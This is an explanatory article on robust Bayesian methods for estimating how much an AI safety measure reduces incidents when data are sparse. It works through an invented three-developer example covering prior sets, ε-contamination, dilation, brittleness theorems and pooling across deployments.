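# Reporting the effect of an AI safety measure across a set of priors when few deployments are observed

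## What is being estimated, and why does the prior matter so much with few deployments?

A *safety measure* is a change that developers make to an AI system to reduce harm, such as adding a filter that blocks some outputs, adding a monitor that flags suspicious sessions, or training the model further on cases it handled badly. Estimating its effect means comparing how often harmful events happen with it and without it. When those events are rare and only a handful of systems have adopted the measure, the counts alone provide little evidence, so the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior, which is what they believed before seeing the data. Robust Bayesian analysis handles this dependence by using many priors instead of one and reporting how much the estimate changes. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers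 are to uncertain inputs.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health after a model update. The relevant conversations are very rare (about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania), and OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures them can shift the reported numbers significantly. The figure also comes from one product at one developer, so someone who wants to know whether the same kind of training would help at another company has only one case to go on.

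### Deployments, incidents and rates

A *deployment* is one AI system in use by one developer in one setting over a stated period. An *incident* is an event that meets a definition of harm which the analyst fixed before counting. Definitions differ, and an analyst who chose among them after seeing the counts could pick the one that made the measure look most effective. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have done so is a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes alleged harms and near harms. Counting methods differ too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's own monitor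 groups news stories within a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news for longer can appear as several entries.

Estimating an incident rate also requires dividing the number of incidents by *exposure*, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured for instance in sessions or users. Most public catalogues don't report exposure, so ten incidents in one may come from a thousand sessions or a billion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, draws on public disclosures, so its counts depend on who publishes, and it seldom includes cases where a safeguard worked.

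Given the exposure, the quantity to estimate is the *rate ratio*, ρ, which is the incident rate with the measure divided by the rate without it. A ρ of 0.5 means the measure halved the incident rate, 1 means no change, and anything above 1 means the rate was higher with the measure.

### The three-developer example

In an invented example, three developers, A, B and C, each add the same safety measure to one deployment and record one million sessions before the change and one million after.

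| Developer | Incidents before | Incidents after | Observed rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |

Incidents fell at every developer, by 60% overall, but the result is uncertain because the counts are small. A deployment with an unchanged underlying rate can easily have eight incidents in one period and three in the next.

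We assume for now that the measure has the same effect, ρ, at all three developers, and that each session has a tiny, independent chance of an incident. The number of incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that are individually unlikely but have many chances to happen. If developer A would average λ incidents per million sessions without the measure, it would average ρλ with it. Nobody knows λ, it probably differs between developers, and it has no bearing on whether the measure works.

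There is an old trick for getting rid of it, which is to take the total number of incidents as known and look only at how that total splits between the two periods. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, write out the identity behind it. The probability of two independent Poisson counts equals the probability of their total, multiplied by the probability that the total divides as it did. The division follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. Cousins and colleagues trace tests built on this fact to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940. For any one incident at A, the chance that it fell in the period with the measure is

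p = ρλ / (ρλ + λ) = ρ / (1 + ρ)

and λ has cancelled. If the measure does nothing, p is 1/2, and each incident is a fair coin toss between before and after. If it halves incidents, p is 1/3. So "the measure cut incidents" and "p is below 1/2" are the same claim. (With E₁ sessions after the change and E₀ before it, the formula becomes ρE₁ / (ρE₁ + E₀).)

Because p depends only on ρ, and ρ is assumed to be the same at all three developers, their counts can be added together. In total, 6 of 21 incidents occurred with the measure, and given the 21, the 6 is a binomial count with probability p. In *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes*, D'Agostini (2020) cautions against blindly summing counts from different measurements, because the sum is only meaningful if the underlying rate stayed constant. Here, the developers only need to have the same ρ and the same proportion of sessions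 before and after the measure. Their incident rates can differ, so developer A's could be four times C's.

### From 21 incidents to a probability

The data favour small values of p. Turning that into a probability that p is below 1/2 takes Bayes' rule, which has three ingredients. The *prior* is the probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown. The *posterior* is the distribution after taking the data into account. In words, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D,

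P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where P(D), the overall probability of the data, only makes the results add up to 1. D'Agostini points out that prior and likelihood enter as equals, each reshaping the other. In everyday measurement the likelihood is so much the narrower of the two that nobody notices the prior. Someone stepping onto a bathroom scale has no need to write down beforehand what they expect to weigh.

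For the three developers, the likelihood is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)¹⁵, with one factor of p for each of the 6 incidents with the measure and one factor of 1 − p for each of the 15 without it. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Because this prior is constant, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. The posterior is Beta(7, 16), a member of a standard family of distributions for unknown proportions, and each parameter is one of the counts plus one.

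The probability that the measure cut incidents is the share of Beta(7, 16) below 1/2, which is 0.974. This equals the chance of at least 7 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, so it is easy to check. D'Agostini instead puts separate flat priors on the two rates and derives a formula for their ratio that gives exactly the same posterior.

The 0.974 is the posterior probability that the measure reduced incidents (ρ below 1). The size of the effect is still very uncertain, since the central 95% of the posterior for ρ runs from 0.16, a cut of five-sixths, to 1.01, a very slight increase. The 0.974 is also not one minus a p-value. The p-value here is 0.039, the chance that 6 or fewer of the 21 incidents would fall in the later period if the measure did nothing. It describes hypothetical data under an assumption of no effect and involves no prior, whereas the 0.974 describes the measure itself and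 depends on the prior.

### What the figure rests on

The uniform prior on p implies definite beliefs about ρ, even though it looks like an absence of opinion. It gives a one-in-three chance that the measure at least halves incidents, the same chance that it at least doubles them, and a one-in-eleven chance that it increases them tenfold or more. Few engineers installing an output filter believe this. The approach in *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016), which also has a claim to neutrality, adds one half to each count where the uniform prior adds one. On these data, it gives a probability of 0.977 that the measure reduces incidents. That is only partly reassuring, because both priors are vague and balanced evenly between benefit and harm, and an analyst with real opinions about the measure would start from a different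 prior.

The effect of real opinions is easier to see in a cruder comparison of just two hypotheses, that the measure halved incidents (p = 1/3) and that it did nothing (p = 1/2). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the odds form of Bayes' rule to AI safety tests. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. A split of 6 and 15 is about 6.6 times as probable if the measure halved incidents as if it did nothing. An analyst who thought the two hypotheses equally likely ends up 87% confident in the halving. With the same data and equally correct arithmetic, a sceptic who has watched many such measures fail, and who put the odds of a halving at 1 to 10, ends up at 40%.

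If they kept the same priors but saw ten times as many incidents in the same proportions, 60 and 150, the factor would grow from 6.6 to about 150 million and their disagreement would vanish. The prior matters more when data are few because the evidence is too weak to outweigh it.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an example from AI evaluation that involves accuracy rather than incidents. They simulated two models on three sets of questions. Model B's true accuracy was slightly higher than model A's on the smallest set and the same on the others. Without a prior, the interval for the difference between the models included zero. With priors worth about 4,000 imagined answers per model, the interval excluded zero in B's favour. That conclusion was correct, but the priors were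 centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, so they favoured B before either model had answered a question. By the same arithmetic, swapping the two priors would have put A ahead.

The 0.974 also depends on the assumption of a common effect across developers, which nobody has tested. With the same uniform prior, developer A's counts alone give a probability of 0.93 that the measure helped there, B's give 0.86 and C's only 0.69. The pooled figure is higher because it treats all 21 incidents as evidence about the same ρ. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* (Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conditioning step to remove baseline rates from studies of drug side effects. It describes the assumption as likely false in its best-known example, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, because the trials differed in doses, patients and length of follow-up.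 AI deployments differ at least as much, and whether pooling is still valid despite those differences is a separate question.

### Many sessions, few deployments

Six million sessions are a lot of data for estimating what happened at A, B and C, because more sessions bring more incidents and a more precise rate ratio for each developer. But the sample size is only three for estimating whether the measure cuts incidents at developers in general, including those that haven't installed it yet.

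Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for confusing the two, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Ten pups from one treated mother are one test of the treatment, yet 46% of the studies had pseudoreplication, and only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit. A published reply, *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, adds the qualification that repeatedly measuring one mouse misleads when the researcher wants to learn about a population larger than that mouse. Similarly, a developer's logs can be ample evidence about its own deployment but very weak evidence about anybody else's.

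A standard formula gives a feel for the loss. Take N observations in groups of m, and let r be the correlation between observations in the same group. For a claim about new groups, the N observations are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a case with 600 rows of data, 20 from each independent unit, and a correlation of 0.6. The 600 rows are worth about 48. Collecting more rows from the same 30 units hardly helps, because as m grows the formula levels off at the number of groups divided by r, which here is 50. For rare incidents the correlation between sessions would be far below 0.6, so these particular numbers don't transfer to the three developers. The ceiling does. However many sessions A, B and C log, they remain three cases, and only a fourth developer adds information about how the measure's effect varies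 from one developer to the next.

The prior can also have the most influence on estimates of that variation. According to *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024), sensitivity to the prior tends to be worst for quantities describing spread, partly because samples are often too small to be informative about them. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), tightening the prior on how much effects differ between trials narrowed the interval for the overall effect by 18.4% in a set of 9 cancer trials and by 5.4% in a set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. With only three deployments, the prior may matter even more.

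We therefore still need to ask how much the 0.974 changes if we replace the uniform prior with others that a reasonable analyst might hold. We also need to ask which problems no choice of prior can fix, such as incidents that went unrecorded once the measure was in place.

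## How does an analysis with a set of priors work?

With a uniform prior, the probability that the measure cut incidents at the three developers is 0.974. To see how much that figure owes to the prior, an analyst writes down a set of priors containing every one they are willing to consider. They apply Bayes' rule to each with the same data, and report the smallest and largest posterior probability that result. These are the *lower* and *upper posterior probability*. In symbols, for a set of priors Γ, a claim A and data D,

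lower = inf P_π(A | D) and upper = sup P_π(A | D), over all π in Γ

where inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the values that the probabilities approach if no prior in the set quite reaches them.

Most useful sets contain infinitely many priors, so analysts don't update them one at a time. They find the priors that give the lowest and highest posterior probabilities, and can then ignore the rest. Suppose a decision requires a probability of at least 0.90. If the posterior probabilities range from 0.92 to 0.98, everyone whose prior is in the set agrees on the decision. If the range is 0.80 to 0.98, they don't all agree, and they need more data or a good argument for a smaller set.

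Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits the idea of using a set of priors to the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that prior information is usually too vague for a single distribution to express. Peter Huber worked out the range of posterior probabilities for one important kind of set in 1973, and in 1984 Berger made the general case for the approach, which he called "the robust Bayesian viewpoint". Peter Walley went further in his 1991 book on imprecise probability, arguing that a rational person need not have a precise probability for everything, so a lower and an upper probability can fully describe what someone believes.

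Berger and Walley would do much the same calculations but choose their sets differently. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, describes this as the difference between a class of reasonable priors and a reasonable class of priors. On the first view, each prior in the set should be one a sensible person could hold. On the second, only the set as a whole has to make sense, and some of its priors may be absurd on their own.

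### Beta priors worth two incidents

The simplest sets vary one or two parameters of a familiar distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding imaginary incidents to the count, *a* of them in the period with the measure and *b* in the period without it. The total *a* + *b* is the prior's weight, and *a* / (*a* + *b*) is its mean. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), with weight 2 and mean 1/2.

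Suppose an analyst keeps the weight at 2 but has no idea what the mean should be. Their set contains every prior Beta(2t, 2 − 2t) with t between 0 and 1. After 6 incidents with the measure and 15 without it, the posterior is

Beta(6 + 2t, 17 − 2t)

Raising t shifts the posterior towards larger values of p, the chance that a given incident fell in the period with the measure. The probability of a cut, meaning that p is below 1/2, therefore falls steadily as t rises, so its extremes are at the two ends of the range of t. As t approaches 0, the posterior approaches Beta(6, 17), and the probability of a cut approaches the chance of at least 6 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.992. As t approaches 1, the probability of a cut approaches the chance of at least 8 heads in 22 tosses, which is 0.933. The analyst reports a range of 0.933 to 0.992.

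Before any data are observed, this set gives no information about whether the measure works. The prior probability of a cut ranges from 0 to 1, because priors with a mean near 0 make a cut almost certain and priors with a mean near 1 make an increase almost certain. Pericchi describes such sets as modelling "near ignorance" and cites a 1996 paper in which Walley used one to learn about the colours of marbles in a bag.

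The analyst does make one strong assumption in choosing the weight. With a weight of 1, the range is 0.961 to 0.987; with 4, it is 0.846 to 0.997; and with 10, it is 0.43 to above 0.999. At a weight of 10, the most pessimistic prior adds ten imaginary incidents to the period with the measure, which changes the counts from 6 with the measure and 15 without it to 16 and 15. Choosing the weight means deciding how many real incidents it should take to outweigh an extreme prior, and the analyst can't determine that from the data.

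### Contaminating the uniform prior

All the priors in the first set are smooth Beta curves. Someone might object that the truth about their beliefs is lumpier than that, for instance because they think there is a fair chance that the measure does nothing at all. The *ε-contamination class* allows for this. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is a starting prior and q, the contamination, is any other distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, interpret ε as the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst thinks possible. Here π₀ is the uniform prior, and q can be anything, including a distribution that puts all of its probability on a single value of p.

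There are far too many possible contaminations to try, but a short argument finds the worst one. Let L(p) be the probability of a 6–15 split for a given p, which is 54,264 × p⁶(1 − p)¹⁵. Averaged over the uniform prior, L is 1/22, because that prior makes all 22 possible splits of 21 incidents equally probable. Let q₁ be the part of the average of L over the contamination that comes from values of p below 1/2, and q₂ the part that comes from 1/2 and above. Bayes' rule then gives

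P(cut | D) = [(1 − ε)(1/22)(0.974) + εq₁] / [(1 − ε)(1/22) + ε(q₁ + q₂)]

This fraction is smallest when q₁ is zero and q₂ is as large as possible. Increasing q₁ adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which raises any fraction below 1, so the worst contamination puts no probability below 1/2. With the top fixed, increasing q₂ lowers the fraction by making the bottom larger. An average of L can't exceed the largest value of L, so q₂ is largest when all of the contamination sits where L is highest among values of 1/2 and above. L peaks at p = 6/21, or about 0.286, and falls from there on, so its highest value in that range is at p = 1/2.

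The lower posterior probability is

0.974 / (1 + 0.569 × ε / (1 − ε))

where 0.569 is L(1/2), which is 0.0259, divided by 1/22. With ε = 0.1 this is 0.974 / 1.063, or 0.916. The upper bound comes from the opposite choice, with all of the contamination at the peak of L. There L is 0.190, or 4.17 times its average under the uniform prior, and the upper posterior probability is

(0.974 + 4.17 × ε / (1 − ε)) / (1 + 4.17 × ε / (1 − ε))

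which is 0.982 for ε = 0.1. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, prove the two formulas for any starting prior and any claim, and credit them to Huber's 1973 paper.

| ε | Lower probability of a cut | Upper probability of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.978 |
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.982 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.995 |

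The lower bound falls below 0.90 when ε is about 0.13, so an analyst who needs 90% confidence can be up to about 13% wrong about the uniform prior, in any way.

The worst contamination represents a sceptic who gives an extra 10% prior probability to the measure having no effect. After the data, this extra probability is still about 6%. The critic who lowers the answer most is the one whose alternative fits the data best. Moving the whole 10% to the measure doubling incidents lowers the answer only from 0.974 to 0.973, because a 6–15 split is 78 times less probable if the measure doubles incidents than if it does nothing.

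### What different sets let an analyst say

Pericchi repeats Berger's four requirements for a set of priors. The set should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and possible to extend to problems with several unknowns. The usual classes of priors meet these requirements to very different degrees, and the three-developer example shows how much the choice of class matters.

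| Set of priors | What the analyst is stating | Probability of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, weight 2, any mean | The prior is worth two incidents | 0.933 to 0.992 |
| 10% contamination, any shape | The uniform prior is 90% right and the rest could be anything | 0.916 to 0.982 |
| 10% contamination, one peak at a halving | As above, but the rest has a single peak at ρ = 0.5 | 0.968 to 0.982 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | No prior probability is wrong by more than 0.1 | 0.873 to 0.999 |
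| Density ratio, factor 2 | The relative plausibility of any two values of p is right to within a factor of 2 | 0.949 to 0.987 |
| Quantiles, halves | A cut has a prior probability of 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Quantiles, quarters | Each quarter of the range of p has a probability of 1/4 | 0.50 to above 0.999 |
| Quantiles, tenths | Each tenth of the range of p has a probability of 1/10 | 0.90 to 0.995 |

The *total variation* class is larger than the contamination class. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) defines it as all distributions that give every event a probability within ε of the original. A prior in this class can rule out values of p that the starting prior allowed. Contamination can't do this because it only scales down the starting prior and adds probability to it. The worst prior in the total variation class here removes all the probability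 from a strip of width 0.1 around the best-fitting values of p and moves it to "no effect", which reduces the lower bound to 0.873.

The *density-ratio* class puts a floor and a ceiling on the prior's density. If the ceiling is twice the floor everywhere, the worst prior sits on the floor below p = 1/2 and on the ceiling above it. The uniform prior gives posterior odds of 37 to 1 in favour of a cut, and the set can at most halve or double them. The ceiling would have to be just over 4 times the floor to bring the lower bound on the posterior probability of a cut down to 0.90. This is probably the easiest class to explain to a colleague, but its ceiling rules out a lump of probability at a single value, so it can't represent the beliefs of somebody who thinks the measure may do exactly nothing.

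*Unimodal* classes keep the contamination but restrict its shape, because few people's beliefs have several separate peaks. Sivaganesan and Berger derived the ranges for contaminations with a single peak, with and without symmetry. In one of Sivaganesan's later examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test, and the question is whether the child's true score is above 100. With 10% contamination, a single-peaked prior and a median fixed at 100, the posterior probability lies between 0.89 and 0.91. Allowing arbitrary contamination reduces the lower bound to 0.82.

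In the three-developer example, requiring each prior to have a single peak doesn't raise the lower bound by itself, because a spike at "no effect" has a single peak. The bound rises to 0.968 only if the analyst also specifies where the peak is, so an analyst who reports 0.968 has to defend that location.

*Quantile* classes seem the most natural because people find it easier to give the probability of a range than to draw a curve. But Pericchi warns that they allow "very wild priors", as the table shows. Suppose an analyst states only that a cut has a prior probability of 1/2. One permitted prior puts the lower half of its probability close to p = 0, where six incidents after the change would be nearly impossible, and the upper half at p = 1/2. After the data, almost all of the probability is on "no effect". Another permitted prior leaves almost all of it on a cut, so the posterior probability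 of a cut ranges from 0 to 1 across the class.

Specifying more quantiles rules out more of the extreme priors, and specifying ten is enough to make the answer usable again. Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses a few stated beliefs to show that a system is safe enough, also works with sets of this kind. Pericchi also mentions *mixture* classes, in which every prior is a blend of smooth curves and the priors differ only in how the curves are blended. These classes exclude spikes from the start, which makes them useful in problems with many unknowns.

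### Ranges, derivatives and trying a few priors by hand

The ranges so far are *global* bounds because they cover every prior in the set, however far it is from the starting one. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* presents the whole approach as a tool for global sensitivity analysis. Berger lists global robustness separately from diagnostics and sensitivity, a topic that includes *local* methods, which measure how fast the answer changes with very small changes from the starting prior.

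For contamination at "no effect", the rate of change at ε = 0 is −0.974 × 0.569, or about −0.55. At this rate, each percentage point of belief that the analyst moves from the uniform prior to "no effect" lowers confidence in the measure by a little over half a percentage point. Linear extrapolation gives 0.918 at ε = 0.1, very close to the exact 0.916, but 0.70 at ε = 0.5, where the exact bound is 0.62. In a model with dozens of unknowns, a derivative often takes much less computation than a global bound, and it shows which assumption deserves attention, but it is unreliable for large changes to the prior.

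Local measures of sensitivity to the prior can also mislead. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that small changes in the prior produce proportionately small changes in the posterior, but that the factor of proportionality grows as data accumulate and the posterior narrows. This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which two analysts' disagreement vanished with ten times as many incidents.

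The two results are about different quantities. If the 10% contamination is all at the best-fitting value of p, it makes up 32% of the posterior with 21 incidents and 59% with 210. The posterior as a whole therefore becomes more sensitive to the prior, as Sprungk's result implies. But the contamination and the rest of the posterior are on the same side of 1/2, and the lower probability of a cut rises from 0.916 to above 0.999. An analyst should compute sensitivity for the claim they intend to make.

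In practice, many people try a few priors and see whether the answer changes, which is neither a global nor a local analysis. Suppose a developer tries the uniform prior (0.974), the prior that adds half an incident to each count (0.977) and a more sceptical one, Beta(5, 5), that adds five to each (0.951). The developer could truthfully report that the probability stayed above 0.95 under three different priors. But all three are smooth curves centred on 1/2, and none includes a lump at "no effect". Within the contamination class, the probability can fall to 0.916 with only a 10% departure from the uniform prior. Trying priors by hand can show that the answer changes, but it can't rule out a larger change under priors that weren't tried.

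### Why not use every possible prior?

Including every possible prior in the set avoids an arbitrary choice among them, but then the data cannot narrow the range of results. One prior in the set gives probability 1 to the measure reducing incidents, and another gives it probability 0. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so the range stays 0 to 1 however many incidents the developers record. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this belief inertia and treats it as one of two famous difficulties with sets of probabilities. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that, in the type of model it studies, updating every prior in a set by Bayes' rule cannot narrow a vacuous range, meaning one that runs from 0 to 1.

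The Beta set with weight 2 also began with a range of 0 to 1, but it ended at 0.933 to 0.992 because it contains no completely certain prior. Its most extreme priors put nearly all their probability on values of p close to 0 or close to 1, and the data contradict both, since there were six incidents with the measure and fifteen without it. Pericchi recommends this compromise, in which the set is vacuous about the question of interest beforehand but the data can still update its priors. However, somebody has to choose the weight, and Pericchi concedes that the available near-ignorance classes still need some elicitation.

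Very large sets of priors are occasionally informative. Pericchi's example is a 1987 argument by Berger and Thomas Sellke about p-values, which also applies to the three developers. Suppose an analyst gives a prior probability of exactly 1/2 to "the measure does nothing" and allows any distribution for the other half. The prior most favourable to the measure puts that other half at p = 6/21, where L is 0.190. At "no effect" L is 0.0259. The posterior probability of no effect is then 0.0259 / (0.0259 + 0.190), or 0.12, and every other prior in the set makes it higher. The p-value for the same data was 0.039. Reading that as a 4% chance that the measure does nothing would understate the chance by at least a factor of three for every prior that starts at even odds.

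### Dilation

A range of probabilities can get wider rather than narrower as data come in, which statisticians call *dilation*. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* illustrates it with two coins, one fair and the other with a completely unknown bias. If somebody tosses both, the probability that they match is exactly 1/2, whatever the bias of the second coin. Now suppose you see that the fair coin landed heads. The coins match only if the other one also landed heads, so the probability of a match has gone from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1. The same would have happened if the fair coin had landed tails, so you knew before looking that you would end up less certain.

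Sources define dilation differently. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* uses the word only when the range widens whatever the data turn out to be, as with the coins. Sprungk uses it for any data set that gives a posterior range containing the prior range and extending beyond it.

By Sprungk's definition, dilation could easily have occurred in the example of the three developers. With 10% contamination, the prior probability of a cut lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The actual data, 6 and 15 incidents, moved that range to between 0.916 and 0.982, which is both higher and narrower. If the 21 incidents had instead split 10 and 11, the uniform prior would have given 0.58 and the contamination class would have given 0.41 to 0.71, a range three times as wide as before the data.

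An even split is poor evidence about the direction of the effect but good evidence against large effects. It makes most of the values of p that the uniform prior covers less probable, which shifts weight to any lump of contamination close to 1/2. For example, a lump placed at "no effect" goes from 10% of the prior to 29% of the posterior. The analyst has not specified which side of 1/2 the contamination is on.

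Defenders of the method can reply that this is the correct reaction. In the coin example, "do they match?" has become "did the unknown coin land heads?", and you never knew anything about that. The original 1/2 was precise only because the fair coin hid your ignorance. The reply seems right for the 10–11 split too, because after such data an analyst should be less sure of the direction of a small effect than a single prior would suggest.

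Other researchers would rather change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study rules that narrow the range, though it also constructs an example in which ordinary conditioning makes an imprecise probability precise. In one example from *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, an alternative called Dempster's rule narrows a vacuous range. But according to the paper, the choice of rule can also cause problems, including "sure loss", where someone who bets on their stated probabilities is certain to lose money. For counting incidents, applying Bayes' rule to every prior is easier to defend, and an occasional wider range is tolerable.

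### Brittleness

The most serious objection comes from theorems by the mathematicians Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan. They also took a set of priors and computed the range of posterior answers, and they found sets for which that range is as wide as possible, no matter how much data there is. They call this *brittleness*.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, begin with an example in which small errors in the assumptions barely change the answer. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. If someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 0.91. The probability is still 0.91 if the person thought there were only 100 coins and the supposedly fair ones are slightly bent. They accept that Bayesian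 answers are stable when there are finitely many possible outcomes, or when a finite number of unknown parameters can describe everything the analyst is unsure about.

The results of Owhadi and colleagues concern outcomes on a continuous scale whose distribution could have any shape. Suppose each observation x is a number between 0 and 1 and the goal is to estimate the mean of x. A full prior is a probability distribution over all possible distributions of x. Nobody can write that down completely, so the analyst specifies finitely many features, such as beliefs about the averages of x, x², and so on up to xᵏ. The set contains every prior that agrees with those beliefs. Owhadi and colleagues prove that if the measurements are precise enough, posterior estimates of the mean across this set span the whole range from 0 to 1, for any k and any number of observations.

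Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, state a bound that shows how precise is precise enough. If the analyst fixes only the beliefs about the mean and sees one observation to within δ, some prior in the set gives a posterior estimate of at least

1 − 4e(2δ/e)^(1/3)

where e is 2.718. For δ of one millionth, that is 0.90, although every prior in the set started with an estimate of 0.5.

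The mechanism resembles that of the wild quantile priors. In the paper's illustration, the single observation is 0.5. The illustration starts with an ordinary family of curves and cuts a very narrow gap around 0.5 in nearly all of them, leaving intact only those whose mean is close to 1. The gap can be as narrow as one likes, so the altered curves are almost indistinguishable from the originals. But the observation falls in the gap, which makes it nearly impossible under every curve except the few left intact. Bayes' rule then moves almost all the belief to those few, and the estimate rises from 1/2 to nearly 1. Leaving intact only the curves whose mean is close to 0 would move the estimate to nearly 0.

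A second theorem gives the same result for arbitrarily small perturbations of a complete model, measured by total variation or a related distance. Two practitioners could reach opposite conclusions from the same observations using models they could not tell apart with any realistic amount of data.

One reply to brittleness is that the worst priors are a cheat, because whoever constructs them has to know where the data will fall. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so anyone who rejects brittleness for this reason should reject the whole method. They have a point, since the upper bound for the three developers comes from a lump of probability at exactly 6/21, a value nobody would have chosen in advance.

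Another reply is that priors with invisible gaps are silly and analysts can exclude them. The paper tests a version of this by limiting how much the probability of the data can vary between distributions. In its example, the quantity of interest has a prior upper bound of 0.5. If every distribution must give the data the same probability, the posterior bound is also 0.5, so the result isn't brittle, but the analyst learns nothing from the data. If the probability can range from half to twice a reference value, the bound rises to 0.8, and with a factor of ten it rises to 0.99. The paper concludes that learning and robustness conflict. That is true of the sets it studies, but it doesn't follow that every compromise is bad, since an analyst who can justify a tight limit gets a usable answer.

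The statistician Christian Hennig suggested that requiring smoothness might allow learning without brittleness, because smooth or single-peaked curves can't drop suddenly around a data point. He was commenting on a later blog post by Owhadi and Scovel, also called *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They replied mainly about a different kind of robustness, which concerns how posteriors behave over many possible data sets. They said that even a smooth prior can fail in that sense if the true distribution lies outside the model. Their reply leaves open whether requiring smoothness would avoid the brittleness in the original theorems.

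Another commenter, David Rohde, proposed dividing the continuous scale into a few bins and working with counts. They agreed with him that this restores stability if the bins are coarse enough, though the analysis loses some ability to converge on the exact truth. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) similarly suggests that robust inference from limited information should perhaps use coarser models.

Sprungk's stability theorem is compatible with brittleness because, as Sprungk explains, the two results define closeness between models differently. Owhadi and colleagues call two models close if they assign similar probabilities to data on average, so close models can still differ completely on the data that actually occurred. Sprungk measures closeness at the observed data, and under that measure small changes to a model have small effects. An analysis should therefore state how wrong the model could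 be about the observed data. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that brittleness does not appear to be primarily due to Bayesian methods and holds more generally, so using non-Bayesian methods may not avoid it.

These theorems mostly do not apply to the three-developer analysis. Each incident has only two possible outcomes, before or after the change, and once the analyst accepts the binomial model, a single number p describes everything unknown. Because the probability of a 6–15 split varies smoothly with p, no prior can remove probability from the observed data alone. In the quantile classes, stating one probability gave a range of 0 to 1, quarters gave 0.50 to nearly 1, tenths gave 0.90 to 0.995, and finer divisions would converge to 0.974. In the continuous problem, Owhadi and Scovel point out, the bounds on the posterior do not converge as the analyst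 adds constraints.

This protection depends on keeping the data coarse and the model fixed. A developer might record a severity score for each incident to several decimal places, because a count discards information. If the analyst then constrained only the mean and variance of the score distribution, the range for average severity could be as wide as the whole scale. Sorting the incidents into three or four grades of severity would lose some detail, but the analyst could still put useful bounds on average severity.

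## Can deployments from different developers be pooled?

The probability of 0.974 depends on the assumption that the measure works equally well at A, B and C, which is hard to believe. A filter on outputs might stop most incidents in a customer-service chatbot but very few in a coding agent, where the harm comes from commands the agent runs. If the effect differs between developers, there are three rate ratios to estimate, each from far fewer incidents.

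Analysing every developer alone is the opposite extreme and also goes too far. The probability of a cut at C is then only 0.69, whatever was observed at A and B. Yet if a filter cut incidents at two companies, there is some reason to expect a cut at a third. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the effects are across developers, which a hierarchical model represents with a single number.

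### Exchangeable effects

An analyst can use such a model if they consider the effects *exchangeable*, meaning that they know nothing beforehand that suggests whose effect is larger. To check this, the analyst can imagine a list of the three true rate ratios with the names removed. If they could only guess which name belongs to which ratio, the effects are exchangeable for them, even if the ratios are very different.

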